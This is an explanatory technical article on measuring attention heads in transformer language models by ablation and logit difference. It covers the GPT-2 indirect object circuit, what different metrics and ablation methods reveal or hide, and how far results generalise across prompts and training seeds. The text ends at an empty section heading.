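# Measuring attention heads by ablation and logit difference: what one set of prompts and one training run can show

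## What is measured when a head is ablated and the logit difference is read?

A transformer language model reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Each layer contains attention heads, units that operate in parallel and carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer what trained networks compute, including what individual heads do. One of their most common tests is to remove, or ablate, a head's output and measure how far the model's score for a right answer drops relative to its score for a wrong one. They call the gap between the two scores the logit difference.

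Attention weights show which tokens a head attends to, but not reliably how much those tokens matter to the output. They are easier to inspect than the effects of ablation, and for some years many researchers took them as explanations. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) recounts how researchers lost confidence in that approach. In 2019, Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention patterns can yield the same prediction, and Serrano and Smith found only a weak correlation between the attention a token receives and its importance to the output. That same year, Michel and colleagues removed the 144 heads of BERT, Google's language model, one at a time and recorded the loss of accuracy. Researchers still use more or less the same method.

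### From text to logits

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. In GPT-2 small, the 124-million-parameter model from OpenAI on which much of this research runs, the vector has 768 entries. Each layer reads the vectors, computes something, and adds its result back on. The running total at each position is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and at any depth it equals the original embedding plus everything that the layers so far have added. After the last layer the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives one number for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. To get probabilities, the model exponentiates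 them and divides by their sum:

$$p(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. The usual notation gives the layer and then the head, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9. (Each layer also has an MLP, a block that processes every position separately; MLPs matter here mainly as parts that can react when a head goes missing.)

An attention head computes a "value" vector from the residual stream at each position. It then takes a weighted average of the value vectors at the current and earlier positions, using its attention pattern as the weights. It multiplies this average by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position.

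The last step needs some care, because the code usually handles all the heads of a layer at once. It stacks the twelve averages, 64 numbers each, into one list of 768 and multiplies the list by a single matrix $W_O$, the output projection. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is the same as giving each head its own block of the matrix and summing:

$$W_O \begin{bmatrix} r^{1} \\ \vdots \\ r^{12} \end{bmatrix} = \sum_{h=1}^{12} W_O^{h}\, r^{h}$$

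So the output of head $h$ is the term $W_O^h r^h$, and ablating the head means replacing that term before the heads' outputs are summed. After the projection, each of the 768 output channels can contain contributions from all twelve heads, so zeroing 64 of those channels can remove part of every head's contribution rather than all of one head's. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this error while auditing an existing implementation.

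### The logit difference and the ablation effect

Take a prompt with a correct next token $c$ and one chosen wrong token $w$. The logit difference is

$$\mathrm{LD} = z_c - z_w$$

Since both probabilities have the same denominator, it cancels when one divides them, and

$$\log \frac{p(c)}{p(w)} = \log \frac{e^{z_c}}{e^{z_w}} = z_c - z_w$$

The logit difference is the natural logarithm of the odds of the correct token against the wrong one. Zero means that the two are equally likely, and each additional unit multiplies the odds by $e$, about 2.7. A single logit has no such meaning, since, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) notes, adding 1 to every logit doesn't change the model's output probabilities.

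The choice of the wrong token determines what the measurement ignores. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, give the example of a head that raises the logits of all first names equally. Such a head helps predict that a name comes next, but not whether the name is Mary or John, so its contribution cancels out when John is the wrong token. Some researchers compare against several alternatives at once. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), which studies models that state how sure they are, subtracts the mean logit of the nine other confidence classes from the logit of the model's original class.

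The model's architecture is another reason to measure in logits. Apart from the final rescaling, the logit difference measures how far the residual stream extends along one fixed direction, the unembedding vector of $c$ minus that of $w$. The residual stream is a sum, so each head adds to the logit difference or subtracts from it. Heimersheim and Nanda argue that this makes the logit difference a more natural unit than probability, where the same contribution from a head can change the probability by one percentage point or forty, depending on what the rest of the model has contributed.

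With $n$ test prompts, the ablation effect of head $h$ is the average fall:

$$\Delta(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\mathrm{LD}_i(\text{intact}) - \mathrm{LD}_i(h\ \text{ablated})\big]$$

The effect $\Delta(h)$ is positive if the model favours the correct token more strongly with the head than without it, and negative if it favours that token less strongly. Ablation may replace the head's output with zeros, an average, or the head's output on another input. In every case the later layers run on the altered residual stream, so $\Delta(h)$ includes the resulting changes in their outputs as well as the loss of the head's own term.

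In an invented example, the intact model gives the correct token a logit of 14.0 and the wrong token 10.5 on one prompt. With a head ablated, the logits are 13.2 and 11.0. The logit difference falls from 3.5 to 2.2, an effect of 1.3. The odds of the correct token over the wrong one fall from about 33:1 to about 9:1, a factor of $e^{1.3}$, or roughly 3.7. The correct token still has the higher logit, so a count of right answers would not change. Of the 1.3 units, 0.8 came from the fall in the correct token's logit and 0.5 from the rise in the wrong token's, but this split can't be recovered from the effect alone.

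Effect sizes from different papers are not always directly comparable. Zhang and Nanda rescale theirs so that 1 means fully restored performance. Huang uses the log-probability of the correct continuation instead of a logit difference, but still subtracts the ablated value from the baseline.

### Indirect object identification

Much of what researchers know about this kind of measurement comes from one small task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object and John the subject, so the logit difference is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 sentences of this form and found a mean logit difference of 3.56, or geometric mean odds of about 35 to 1. The indirect object had a higher logit than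 the subject in 99.3% of sentences, but its average probability was only 49%. These figures are compatible because the logit difference compares only two tokens, while the sentence can also continue with "the" or "his".

Wang and colleagues then looked for the circuit, the set of components that carries out the behaviour, and identified 26 heads. When they ablated everything outside that set, the remaining heads still gave 87% of the full model's logit difference. According to them, the circuit finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left.

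Duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" to the first and detect the repetition. A pair of induction heads, helped by heads that attend to the previous token, gets the same information by another route. Four *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) then carry the information to the end of the sentence, where it steers later heads away from John. To see what these heads transmit, Wang and colleagues replaced their outputs with outputs from altered sentences. Replacing the information about which name was repeated with a random name lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45. Inverting the information about where the repeated name first stood lowered it to −0.99, which means John's logit now exceeded Mary's. The heads evidently transmit mostly the position of the repeated name and, to a lesser extent, the name itself.

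The *name movers*, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, produce the answer. From the last token they attend mainly to Mary, with an average weight of 0.59, and they copy what they attend to. In a separate check, Wang and colleagues passed the residual stream at name tokens through each head's weights. The original name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

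Heads 10.7 and 11.10, the *negative name movers*, attend to names in the same way but push the logit of the name down, which lowers the logit difference. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads might hedge the prediction, which would limit the loss when the model is confidently wrong.

Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, expecting the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. These eight heads, the *backup name movers*, make up the last class, and several show little sign of the role while the regular name movers are in place. The 5% drop therefore understates the importance of the regular name movers, whose direct contributions to the answer are among the largest in the model.

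### Probes, templates, seeds and checkpoints

Here, a *probe* is one test prompt together with its designated correct and wrong tokens. (Elsewhere in the field, the word usually means a classifier trained on a network's activations.) A *template* is a sentence frame that yields many probes when its names or other words are changed, such as "After B and A went to the PLACE, B gave an OBJECT to A". Wang and colleagues used 15 templates, each in two orders of the names, with 100 first names. This allows almost 300,000 combinations even before the places and objects vary, but they all use the same 15 sentence frames.

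A *seed* is a number that fixes the random choices in a training run. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained BERT 25 times with the same architecture, data and settings, so the 25 models differ only in their random initial weights and the order of the training examples. Seeds can also fix other random choices, such as the prompts, so "five seeds" in a paper may not mean five training runs. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) repeated their study of the indirect object task with five seeds, but these generated five sets of prompts for the one published GPT-2 small. Their repetition is good evidence about prompts but doesn't show what a retrained GPT-2 would do.

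A *checkpoint* is a copy of the model's weights saved at one point in training. Sellam and colleagues released 28 intermediate checkpoints for each of five runs. The checkpoints of one run share the same initial weights and data order, so a study of all 28 gives a detailed history of one model, not a study of 28 models.

### Three scopes of claim

Let $e(h, s, x)$ be the effect of ablating head $h$ on probe $x$ in the model trained from seed $s$. The same measurements can support claims at three levels of generality.

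1. **This model on these prompts.** The claim concerns the average of $e$ over the probes actually run. Apart from bugs and rounding there is no uncertainty in it, because the same network on the same prompt gives the same logits every time.
2. **This model on a task.** The claim concerns the average over all the prompts that make up the task, of which the probes are a sample. Now it matters how many probes there were and how they were chosen.
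3. **Models trained this way.** The claim concerns an average over seeds as well, and the sample consists of training runs.

A result on one set of prompts may not hold for the task in general. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi gave GPT-2 small 300 sentences in which one person gives another one of eight things. It failed on 42 of the 45 sentences about "the keys" (93.3%) and on 19 of the 255 about anything else (7.5%). A researcher who tested only one object would have judged the model hopeless or competent depending on a noun that most people would treat as filler. They scored the model on whether the first word it generated was the right name, and "gave the keys to the" is a natural continuation, so the logit difference between the two names may have suffered much less. Checking this requires more than one object. Heimersheim and Nanda also stress that patching experiments, which replace a component's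 activation with one from another prompt, don't show how the model behaves outside the prompt distribution on which they were run.

For the third scope, Sellam and colleagues distinguish between an *artifact*, which is a particular trained model, and the *procedure* that made it: architecture, training data, initialisation scheme and loss function. Most published results are about artifacts. Generalising about heads is harder still because, as Trott (2025) explains in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, their order within a layer is arbitrary. Head 9.9 in a retrained GPT-2 need not correspond to head 9.9 in the published one, so the average of $e(h, s, x)$ over seeds with $h$ held fixed is well defined but of no interest. A general claim has to identify heads some other way, such as by what they do, roughly how deep in the network they are,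 or when they appear in training.

Trott looked at nine seeds in each of four sizes of Pythia, a family of openly released models with saved checkpoints. Heads that attend to the previous token appeared at much the same point in training in every run, but not reliably in the same layer. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports a similar pattern for the heads that help Pythia-14M tell apart the senses of ambiguous words. The ability developed similarly across seeds, but the layer containing the key heads varied. A finding about when such heads develop may therefore hold for other training runs even if a finding that they are in layer 3, for example, does not.

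### How strong a claim about a head can be

Scope is how widely a claim applies. A claim about what the head does can also be weak or strong, and Huang ranks this strength on a ladder of five rungs. For name mover 9.9, the rungs would be as follows.

| Rung | The claim about head 9.9 | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | It attends to "Mary" when the model answers "Mary" | Observing activations |
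| Decodability | Its output contains enough information to recover the name | Training a classifier on its output |
| Intervention effect | Ablating it lowers the logit difference | Ablation, compared with ablating other heads |
| Specific causal contribution | The loss is particular to this task and not general damage | The same ablation on a different task |
| Mechanistic role | It copies the name it attends to into the prediction | Patching, and tests of how its output depends on its input |

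Huang places the results of that study on GPT-2 small at the third rung because ablating the selected heads hurt a copying task more than ablating comparable heads did, but the evidence that the damage was specific to copying did not hold up. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about ablation using computer scientist Judea Pearl's older ladder, which runs from association through intervention to counterfactuals. On this reading, an ablation that changes the model's behaviour establishes that this particular intervention has an effect on the prompts evaluated. It does not establish that the ablated part is *the* mechanism, since other accounts of the network may fit the same result.

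A study can have strong evidence about what a head does but be narrow in scope, or the reverse. Wang and colleagues come close to the strongest kind of evidence for the name movers, showing what these heads attend to, what they copy and what happens without them, but only in one trained model on one family of sentences. Trott covers 36 training runs, the widest scope of the three studies, but measured only attention patterns, which are the weakest kind of evidence, and says that the heads' role in the models' predictions remains uninvestigated.

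A single probe supports a claim only at the first scope, and at the third rung at best: in this model, on this sentence, removing this head changed the logit difference by this amount. More probes, properly sampled, extend the claim to the task, but no number of them extends it to other training runs, because even a thousand sentences run on GPT-2 small test only one of the models that its training procedure could have produced. One seed is still enough to show that such training *can* produce a name mover, and one seed without any would refute the claim that it always does. Estimating how often it does requires several runs.

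## What does a change in logit difference show, and what does it hide?

These claims, whatever their scope, rest on the logit difference, which uses just two of the roughly 50,000 logits GPT-2 computes at each position. *Beyond Patching* (2026), a study of whether paraphrased prompts lead to the same circuit, still calls a version of this metric canonical for tasks like indirect object identification. There are good reasons to use it, but the logit difference can stay unchanged while the model stops giving the right answer, and it can fall by three quarters while accuracy hardly changes.

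### Why the metric is popular

Accuracy changes only when an ablation changes whether the correct token ranks above a rival. Usually many heads contribute to an answer and no single one decides it. As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, accuracy can therefore make an important head look irrelevant, or make one head look solely responsible because ablating it happened to change the answer. If the model already gets everything wrong, accuracy can't fall, although log-probability still can, as Huang found. The logit difference is continuous, so small contributions show up in it.

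Probability is continuous too, but it can't go below zero, and this makes harmful heads hard to find. Zhang and Nanda showed this with the two negative name movers, the heads that push the right name down. They changed the second "John" in each sentence to "Mary", and GPT-2 small then gave "Mary" an average probability of only 0.03. Next, they restored one head at a time to its output on the original sentence. Restoring a head that works against "Mary" could lower that average by at most 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect lay two standard deviations from the mean, which here meant below −0.027. Head 11.10 scored −0.022, so they didn't detect it by probability, but they did by logit difference. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability of the original answer fell to 0.0005, and they could detect both negative heads by logit difference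 but neither by probability.

The third attraction is that the logit difference is nearly a sum of separate contributions. The qualification "nearly" comes from the final normalisation. Before unembedding, GPT-2 subtracts the mean of the residual stream's entries and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $r_k$ be what component $k$ has added to the stream, with its mean removed, and let $d$ be the unembedding vector of the correct token minus that of the wrong one, with the normalisation's learned weights folded in. Then, for some constant $b$,

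$$\mathrm{LD} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_k d\cdot r_k + b$$

If we hold $\sigma$ at its intact value, head $h$ contributes exactly $d\cdot r_h/\sigma$ to the logit difference. But $\sigma$ depends on the whole stream, including the head's own output. Suppose a head adds nothing along $d$, but removing it shrinks $\sigma$ by 2%. Ignoring $b$, a logit difference of 3.50 then becomes 3.57, so the head appears to have slightly lowered the logit difference.

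In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in GPT-2 small. For every head, on 1,000 stretches of text, they compared the contribution computed with $\sigma$ frozen to the true direct effect, which they calculated by subtracting the head's output from the final residual stream and recomputing the normalisation. The average discrepancy was 49% of the average direct effect. It was zero in a version of the model they had fine-tuned to work without dividing by $\sigma$.

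The 49% was measured on the logit of the correct token, so it doesn't carry over to logit differences. Rescaling changes a logit difference only in proportion to its size, and a single logit may be much larger, so rescaling can change it more. Frozen contributions are still an approximation. An ablation that reruns the model doesn't depend on them, because the normalisation adjusts as in any other run.

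### When a third token takes over

Suppose the correct token, the wrong token and a third token have logits of 10, 7 and 6, and that every other token is negligible. One ablation changes these logits to 4, 1 and 6. Another raises only the wrong token's logit, giving 10, 9 and 6.

| | Intact (10, 7, 6) | Ablation A (4, 1, 6) | Ablation B (10, 9, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 3 | 3 | 1 |
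| Probability of the correct token | 0.94 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| Log-probability of the correct token | −0.07 | −2.13 | −0.33 |
| Correct token on top? | Yes | No | Yes |
| KL divergence from the intact output | 0 | 1.96 | 0.17 |

KL divergence, in the last row, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the log of the ratio of each token's intact probability to its ablated probability, averaged across tokens with the intact probabilities as weights.

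Ablation A ruins the answer and has an ablation effect of exactly zero. Ablation B has an effect of 2, and the model would still answer correctly. A researcher who ranked the two heads by logit difference would get the opposite order from one who used any other row. The reason is visible when the log-probability of the correct token $c$ is written in terms of the logit difference from the wrong token $w$:

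$$\log p(c) = -\log\Big(1 + e^{-\mathrm{LD}} + \sum_{u\neq c,w} e^{z_u - z_c}\Big)$$

The final sum covers every token except the two being compared, and the logit difference does not include it. Under ablation A, this sum grows from 0.02 to 7.4.

Whether this is a defect depends on the question. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference partly because it cancels out the effect of heads that raise the logits of all names equally. But it is a mistake to take a steady logit difference to mean that the model still does the task.

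### How the other metrics compare

Log-probability would have revealed the effect of ablation A, but it saturates once the correct token is well ahead. At a probability of 0.99, it is already −0.01, so it can barely rise even if the token's lead grows. Heads that only make names in general more likely also raise the log-probability of the correct one. Probability has both problems, and because it is exponential in the logits, it also exaggerates effects near the point where one token overtakes another.

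This exaggeration may explain a result from 2023. Meng and colleagues had proposed that language models retrieve facts mainly at the last token of the subject, such as "Tower" in "The Eiffel Tower is in". Zhang and Nanda tested this in GPT-2 XL. They corrupted the subject, then restored the original MLP outputs at one token position at a time, five layers at a time. They added up the effects over all layers and divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the middle subject tokens.

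Corrupting the prompt by swapping in another subject gave a ratio of 4.33 measured by probability and 1.22 measured by logit difference. The last token mattered more on both metrics, but much more by probability and only slightly more by logit difference. Adding random noise to the subject instead gave ratios of 1.74 and 0.77, so the metrics disagreed about which positions mattered more. The experiment concerned MLPs, but the choice of metric matters for attention heads too. Measuring by probability can make a computation look much more concentrated in one place than measuring by logit difference does.

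KL divergence compares whole output distributions, so it needs no designated wrong token. But it counts changes that are irrelevant to the question being studied, and it doesn't distinguish changes for the better from changes for the worse. It can also become infinite in practice, as Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* when the computer rounded some of Pythia-160M's very small probabilities to zero.

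The raw logit of the correct token is harder to defend because it has no fixed baseline. This may matter in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, where Xu (2026) ablated a group of heads in Pythia 1B on ordinary text and compared the damage with that from ablating five random groups of the same size. The loss (the negative log-probability of the correct token) was 1.95 standard deviations above the random average, while the correct token's logit was 52.5 standard deviations below its own random average. Xu's explanation is that the heads matter but later parts of the network partly make up for their absence.

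That could be right. But if the ablation lowered *all* the logits by a similar amount, the correct token's logit would plunge and the loss would stay put, with no compensation anywhere. The logit difference would help to tell these apart, since a common shift cancels in it. (A standard deviation estimated from five random groups is also a shaky unit, and a figure like 52.5 may owe as much to five similar controls as to a large effect.)

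### When the margin moves and the answer does not

Results like Ablation B's also occur in real models. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) ablated heads in three models with about a billion active parameters, on four tasks, and found two cases where the logit difference shrank a great deal but accuracy hardly changed.

The first was in OLMoE 1B-7B, a model that uses about one billion of its seven billion parameters per token. Xu gave it 500 indirect object sentences and ablated the five heads that looked most like S-inhibition heads, which in GPT-2 small steer the answer away from the repeated name. The mean logit difference fell from 3.95 to 0.95, which lowered the typical odds of the right name over the wrong one from about 52:1 to 2.6:1, but accuracy rose by 0.6 percentage points. Ablating the five heads that looked most like name movers lowered accuracy by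 18 points. Xu concludes that in this model one group of heads determines which token wins and another determines by how much.

The intact model's accuracy was only 58.6%, which complicates this case a little. The right name had a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.6% of sentences, but in about 41% of sentences some other token, such as a function word or a punctuation mark, had a higher logit than both names. Accuracy on those sentences was already zero, so removing the S-inhibition heads couldn't lower it. On the rest, the wrong name's logit could rise a lot relative to the right name's without exceeding it. A net change of 0.6 points could also combine gains on some sentences with losses on others.

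The second case was OLMo 1B on the "greater-than" task. The prompt states that something lasted, for example, "from the year 1732 to the year 17", and any two-digit continuation above 32 counts as correct. OLMo got 99.6% right. Ablating five heads that attend to the starting year lowered the logit difference from about 5.0 by 1.98, but lowered accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points.

Here, "logit difference" instead means the mean logit of all the years above the starting year minus the mean logit of all the years below it. This mean gives a year that the model would never output the same weight as its top prediction. Accuracy requires only that some later year still has the highest logit. With dozens of acceptable answers, that is much easier than keeping one particular name ahead.

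Xu argues from these two cases that accuracy is the wrong primary metric for ablation studies. The cases do show that accuracy alone can miss a large effect. Xu also suggests that larger and more redundant models implement some abilities as a bias on the whole output distribution, but that claim needs more evidence than two cases from one training run each. GPT-2 small gave the right name the higher logit in only 57% of Xu's sentences, compared with 99.3% in the original study by Wang and colleagues. Xu concludes that the model is too small for the task, but such a gap on nearly the same kind of sentence suggests a difference in set-up, which someone should find before comparing effect sizes across the two studies.

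### Which wrong token?

The choice of wrong token determines what the logit difference measures. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) frames the task as explaining why a model predicted a target word rather than a *foil*, and a different foil may call for a different explanation. The other name is the obvious foil in the indirect object task, but many tasks have no obvious foil.

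*Beyond Patching* pairs each prompt with an altered version and uses the altered version's correct answer as the wrong token. This works well when answers are single tokens, but country names often take several. The study then compares only the first tokens, so two countries whose names begin with the same token would have a logit difference of zero regardless of what information the model encodes about them.

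For open-ended text, *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) starts from a token that the model got wrong and searches the model's ten most likely tokens for the highest-ranked one that would have led to a better continuation. If there is none, it repeats the search with a stronger model from the same family, and if that also fails, a person chooses a token. The rule is sensible, but every step requires judgement, so two researchers could measure different things on the same prompt.

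Another option is to use several wrong answers. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) compares the correct option's logit with the mean over all four options of a multiple-choice question, so that a component can get credit for lowering any of the other three. A mean, however, can hide one strong rival among several weak ones. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, therefore define a margin against the strongest wrong candidate:

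$$m(x) = z_{c} - \max_{k \neq c} z_{k}$$

The margin between the correct token and its strongest rival is negative exactly when the model prefers some wrong candidate. In the invented example, it goes from 3 to −2 under ablation A, provided the third token is on the list of candidates. But this margin is not additive, because the strongest rival can change from one run to the next, and the two margins then refer to different directions in the residual stream.

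Even with a well-chosen wrong token, the logit difference can fall either because the head contributed to the task or because ablating it caused general damage that pushed the output towards uniformity. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about such damage when patching a corrupted model that strongly favours the wrong answer. A patch that merely breaks the model weakens its preference for that answer, which can look like a partial repair. An intact model favours the right answer, so general damage from an ablation reduces that answer's lead and makes the head look as if it had contributed to the task. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two tokens separately.

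### What an average can hide

The ablation effect is a mean over probes. If a head raises the logit difference by 1.5 on half the probes and lowers it by 1.5 on the other half, its mean effect is zero, the same as for a head that does nothing. If it raises the difference on 60% of probes and lowers it on 40%, the mean is 0.3, which makes the head look weakly helpful even though it shifts every probe by 1.5 in one direction or the other.

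Work on whole circuits gives evidence that this happens in practice. Zhang and colleagues took the 26-head indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small and replaced everything outside it with average activations. On a scale where 1 means the full model's mean logit difference, the circuit scored 0.956. It also chose the same name as the full model on 99.5% of the sentences that the model got right. But it reproduced only 15.2% of the model's errors, and gave the correct name on the other sentences that the model got wrong.

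Correcting the model's errors barely changes the mean logit difference because errors are rare. In one test set, the model preferred the wrong name in 225 of 26,000 sentences. If the circuit moved the logit difference on each of these from −0.5 to +1, the overall mean would rise by about 0.013.

Zhang and colleagues found that, on this task, every circuit they tested reproduced errors less often than correct answers with similarly small margins. The gap therefore isn't just a result of close calls, which any approximation would get wrong about half the time. When they restored 63 of the omitted head outputs, each for one head at one token position, the share of errors reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Some heads outside the circuit thus contribute to particular wrong answers, and a researcher looking only at mean logit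 differences would have had little reason to include them.

### Dividing by a small number

Researchers often divide an effect by the intact logit difference to express a head's contribution as a percentage of the behaviour. Suppose an ablation lowers the logit difference from 4.0 to 3.0 on one probe and from 0.05 to −0.15 on another. The falls are 1.0 and 0.2, or 25% and 400%. The average of the percentages is 212.5%, and almost all of it comes from the probe with the smaller fall. If the second probe had started at −0.05 and fallen by the same 0.2, its score would have been −400%, and the negative average would have made the head look harmful.

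Wu and colleagues traced a known puzzle in circuit research to this kind of division. A circuit may match the full model well on average and appear to fail wildly on individual sentences. Let $Q$ be the change in the output metric when a corrupted prompt is replaced by the clean one. The unfaithfulness of a circuit is then

$$U = \left|1 - \frac{Q_{\text{circuit}}}{Q_{\text{model}}}\right|$$

Wu and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on whether a verb should be singular or plural, using the difference in probability between the two forms as the metric. They found a separate circuit for each sentence, so that no circuit was a compromise between sentences. A score of zero is perfect, and most scores were low, but the score for one sentence reached about 20. For that sentence, a circuit of 31 connections scored 0.27, and adding more connections raised the score to around 80.

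The extreme scores came mostly from sentences where $Q_{\text{model}}$ was close to zero. But before the division, the gap between circuit and model tended to be larger where $Q_{\text{model}}$ was larger. So the sentences with the worst scores generally weren't the ones where circuit and model differed most.

Small denominators are only part of the explanation, according to Wu and colleagues. A few connections account for much of the model's response to a sentence when that response is strong, but weak responses are spread more thinly over many connections, so a circuit of fixed size captures a smaller share of the contributions. These trends held fairly well across three tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, with some exceptions on the greater-than task.

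Their remedy is to divide the sum of the circuit's effects by the sum of the model's. The same method works for heads. In the example above, the logit differences fall by a total of 1.2 from a total of 4.05, or 30%, which is a fair description of what happened. The method fails only when the total logit difference is near zero, as it may be early in training, and then it is best to report the effect in logits.

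Wu and colleagues call the variation between sentences largely benign, which is convincing as an explanation of the extreme scores. But a ratio of sums gives little weight to sentences on which the model is nearly undecided, and many errors probably occur on those sentences. The ratio would not reveal the failure that Zhang and colleagues found.

### What to report together

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing many metrics, since each takes little compute once the model has run, and they trust the logit difference most where the metrics disagree. For head ablation, the most useful addition is probably the log-probability of each of the two tokens, before and after. Their difference equals the logit difference, and unlike raw logits they have a fixed baseline. Under ablation A, both log-probabilities fall by 2.07, so some other token has gained probability. Under ablation B, the correct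 token's log-probability falls by 0.26 and the wrong token's rises by 1.74, so most of the change in logit difference comes from the wrong token.

Accuracy belongs alongside these measures, preferably both how often the correct token scores higher than the designated wrong one and how often it scores higher than every other token in the vocabulary. In OLMoE, those figures were 99.6% and 58.6% before ablation, so a reader who knew only one would misjudge what the model can do. Xu also recommends measuring the change in the whole distribution, for example with KL divergence. If that change is large but the log-probabilities of both tokens have barely moved, the head does something on these prompts that the chosen pair of tokens doesn't capture.

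A report should give all of these results for each probe, or at least their spread and how many probes moved in each direction. If it gives a change as a percentage, it should also give the logit difference before ablation, because losing half of 0.4 is a very different finding from losing half of 4.

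## Does the result depend on how the head is removed and how the network reacts?

The ablation effect $\Delta(h)$ also depends on what the researcher writes into the residual stream in place of the head's output, and on how the later layers respond. Changing the replacement can change how the same heads rank in importance. The later layers can more than offset the loss of a group of heads, leaving the logit difference slightly higher than before.

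### What to put in the head's place

Let $o(x)$ be the vector that the head adds to the residual stream on prompt $x$. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) compared the three usual replacements for $o(x)$ with a fourth of their own.

| Method | Replacement for $o(x)$ | Question it answers | What is abnormal about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | What if the head wrote nothing? | Later layers may never have received a zero from this head |
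| Mean | $\mathbb{E}_{x'}[o(x')]$ | What if the head wrote its average output on every prompt? | An average of many outputs may resemble no real one |
| Resample | $o(x')$ for a random prompt $x'$ | What if the head were reading another prompt? | The vector is real but may contradict the rest of the stream |
| Optimal | $a^*=\arg\min_a \mathbb{E}_x[\mathcal{L}(M(x;a),M(x))]$ | How well could the model do if the head carried no information about the prompt? | The vector may resemble no real output, though it does the least harm |

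Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's output, $M(x;a)$ is the output with the head fixed at the vector $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss that grows with the difference between these outputs. There is no formula for $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

None of the four replacements depends on $x$, so each deletes all the information that the head carried about the prompt. Activation patching often deletes less, because its replacement comes from a matched prompt, such as the same sentence with different names, and so keeps the information that the two prompts share.

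A replacement can also do damage by inserting misleading information, which Li and Janson call *spoofing*. If a name mover's output is replaced with its output from a sentence about Alice, later layers receive evidence for Alice in a sentence that doesn't mention her. Optimal ablation minimizes this damage, and its loss can't exceed that of the other three methods. The expected loss from resample ablation, for instance, is an average over many fixed vectors, so it can't be lower than the loss for the best one. Li and Janson therefore attribute any excess over optimal ablation to spoofing.

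On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, the optimal-ablation effect for the median component, counting both heads and MLPs, was 33.0% of the mean-ablation effect, 17.7% of the resample-ablation effect and 11.1% of the zero-ablation effect. The ranking of the components also depended on the ablation method. Li and Janson compared each ranking with one obtained by patching in outputs from the same sentences with different names. The rank correlation was 0.91 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.59 for zero ablation.

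These effects are increases in loss, so the ratios may not carry over to the logit difference, which doesn't change when a disruption shifts both names' logits equally. Optimal ablation doesn't directly carry over either, because a search for the vector that keeps the logit difference highest could find one that raises it above its intact value, for example by weakening the negative name movers.

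For the logit difference, one can work out part of the disagreement by hand. Let $d_x$ be the direction in the residual stream that favours the correct token over the wrong one on probe $x$, and hold the final normalisation fixed. Averaged over the probes, the direct contribution lost is

$$\text{zero:}\quad \mathbb{E}[d_x\cdot o(x)]$$

$$\text{mean or resample:}\quad \mathbb{E}[d_x\cdot o(x)]-\mathbb{E}[d_x]\cdot\mathbb{E}[o(x)]$$

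provided that the replacements come from the same set of probes. The subtracted term is what the head would still contribute if it wrote its average output every time. In the indirect object task each name is right about as often as it is wrong, so $\mathbb{E}[d_x]$ is close to zero and the two expressions nearly agree. Any large disagreement between the methods must then come from the reactions of later parts of the network. But if the same pair of tokens is correct and wrong on every probe, $d_x$ never changes, and the second expression is exactly zero for every head. A researcher who tests "is" against "are" with singular subjects only, and averages over those same prompts, will find by mean ablation that no head contributes directly to the answer.

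When the probes include both verbs in unequal numbers, zero ablation and mean ablation can pick out different heads. Suppose that three quarters of the probes call for "is" and the rest for "are". Head A always raises "is" over "are" by 1, and head B raises whichever verb is right by 0.4. Zero ablation gives direct effects of 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B, while mean ablation gives 0 for A and 0.3 for B. A has the larger effect under zero ablation because its fixed preference for "is" helps on most of these probes, but only B responds to the subject. A researcher who used only zero ablation would probably misidentify A as the head for verb agreement.

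### How far a published result moves

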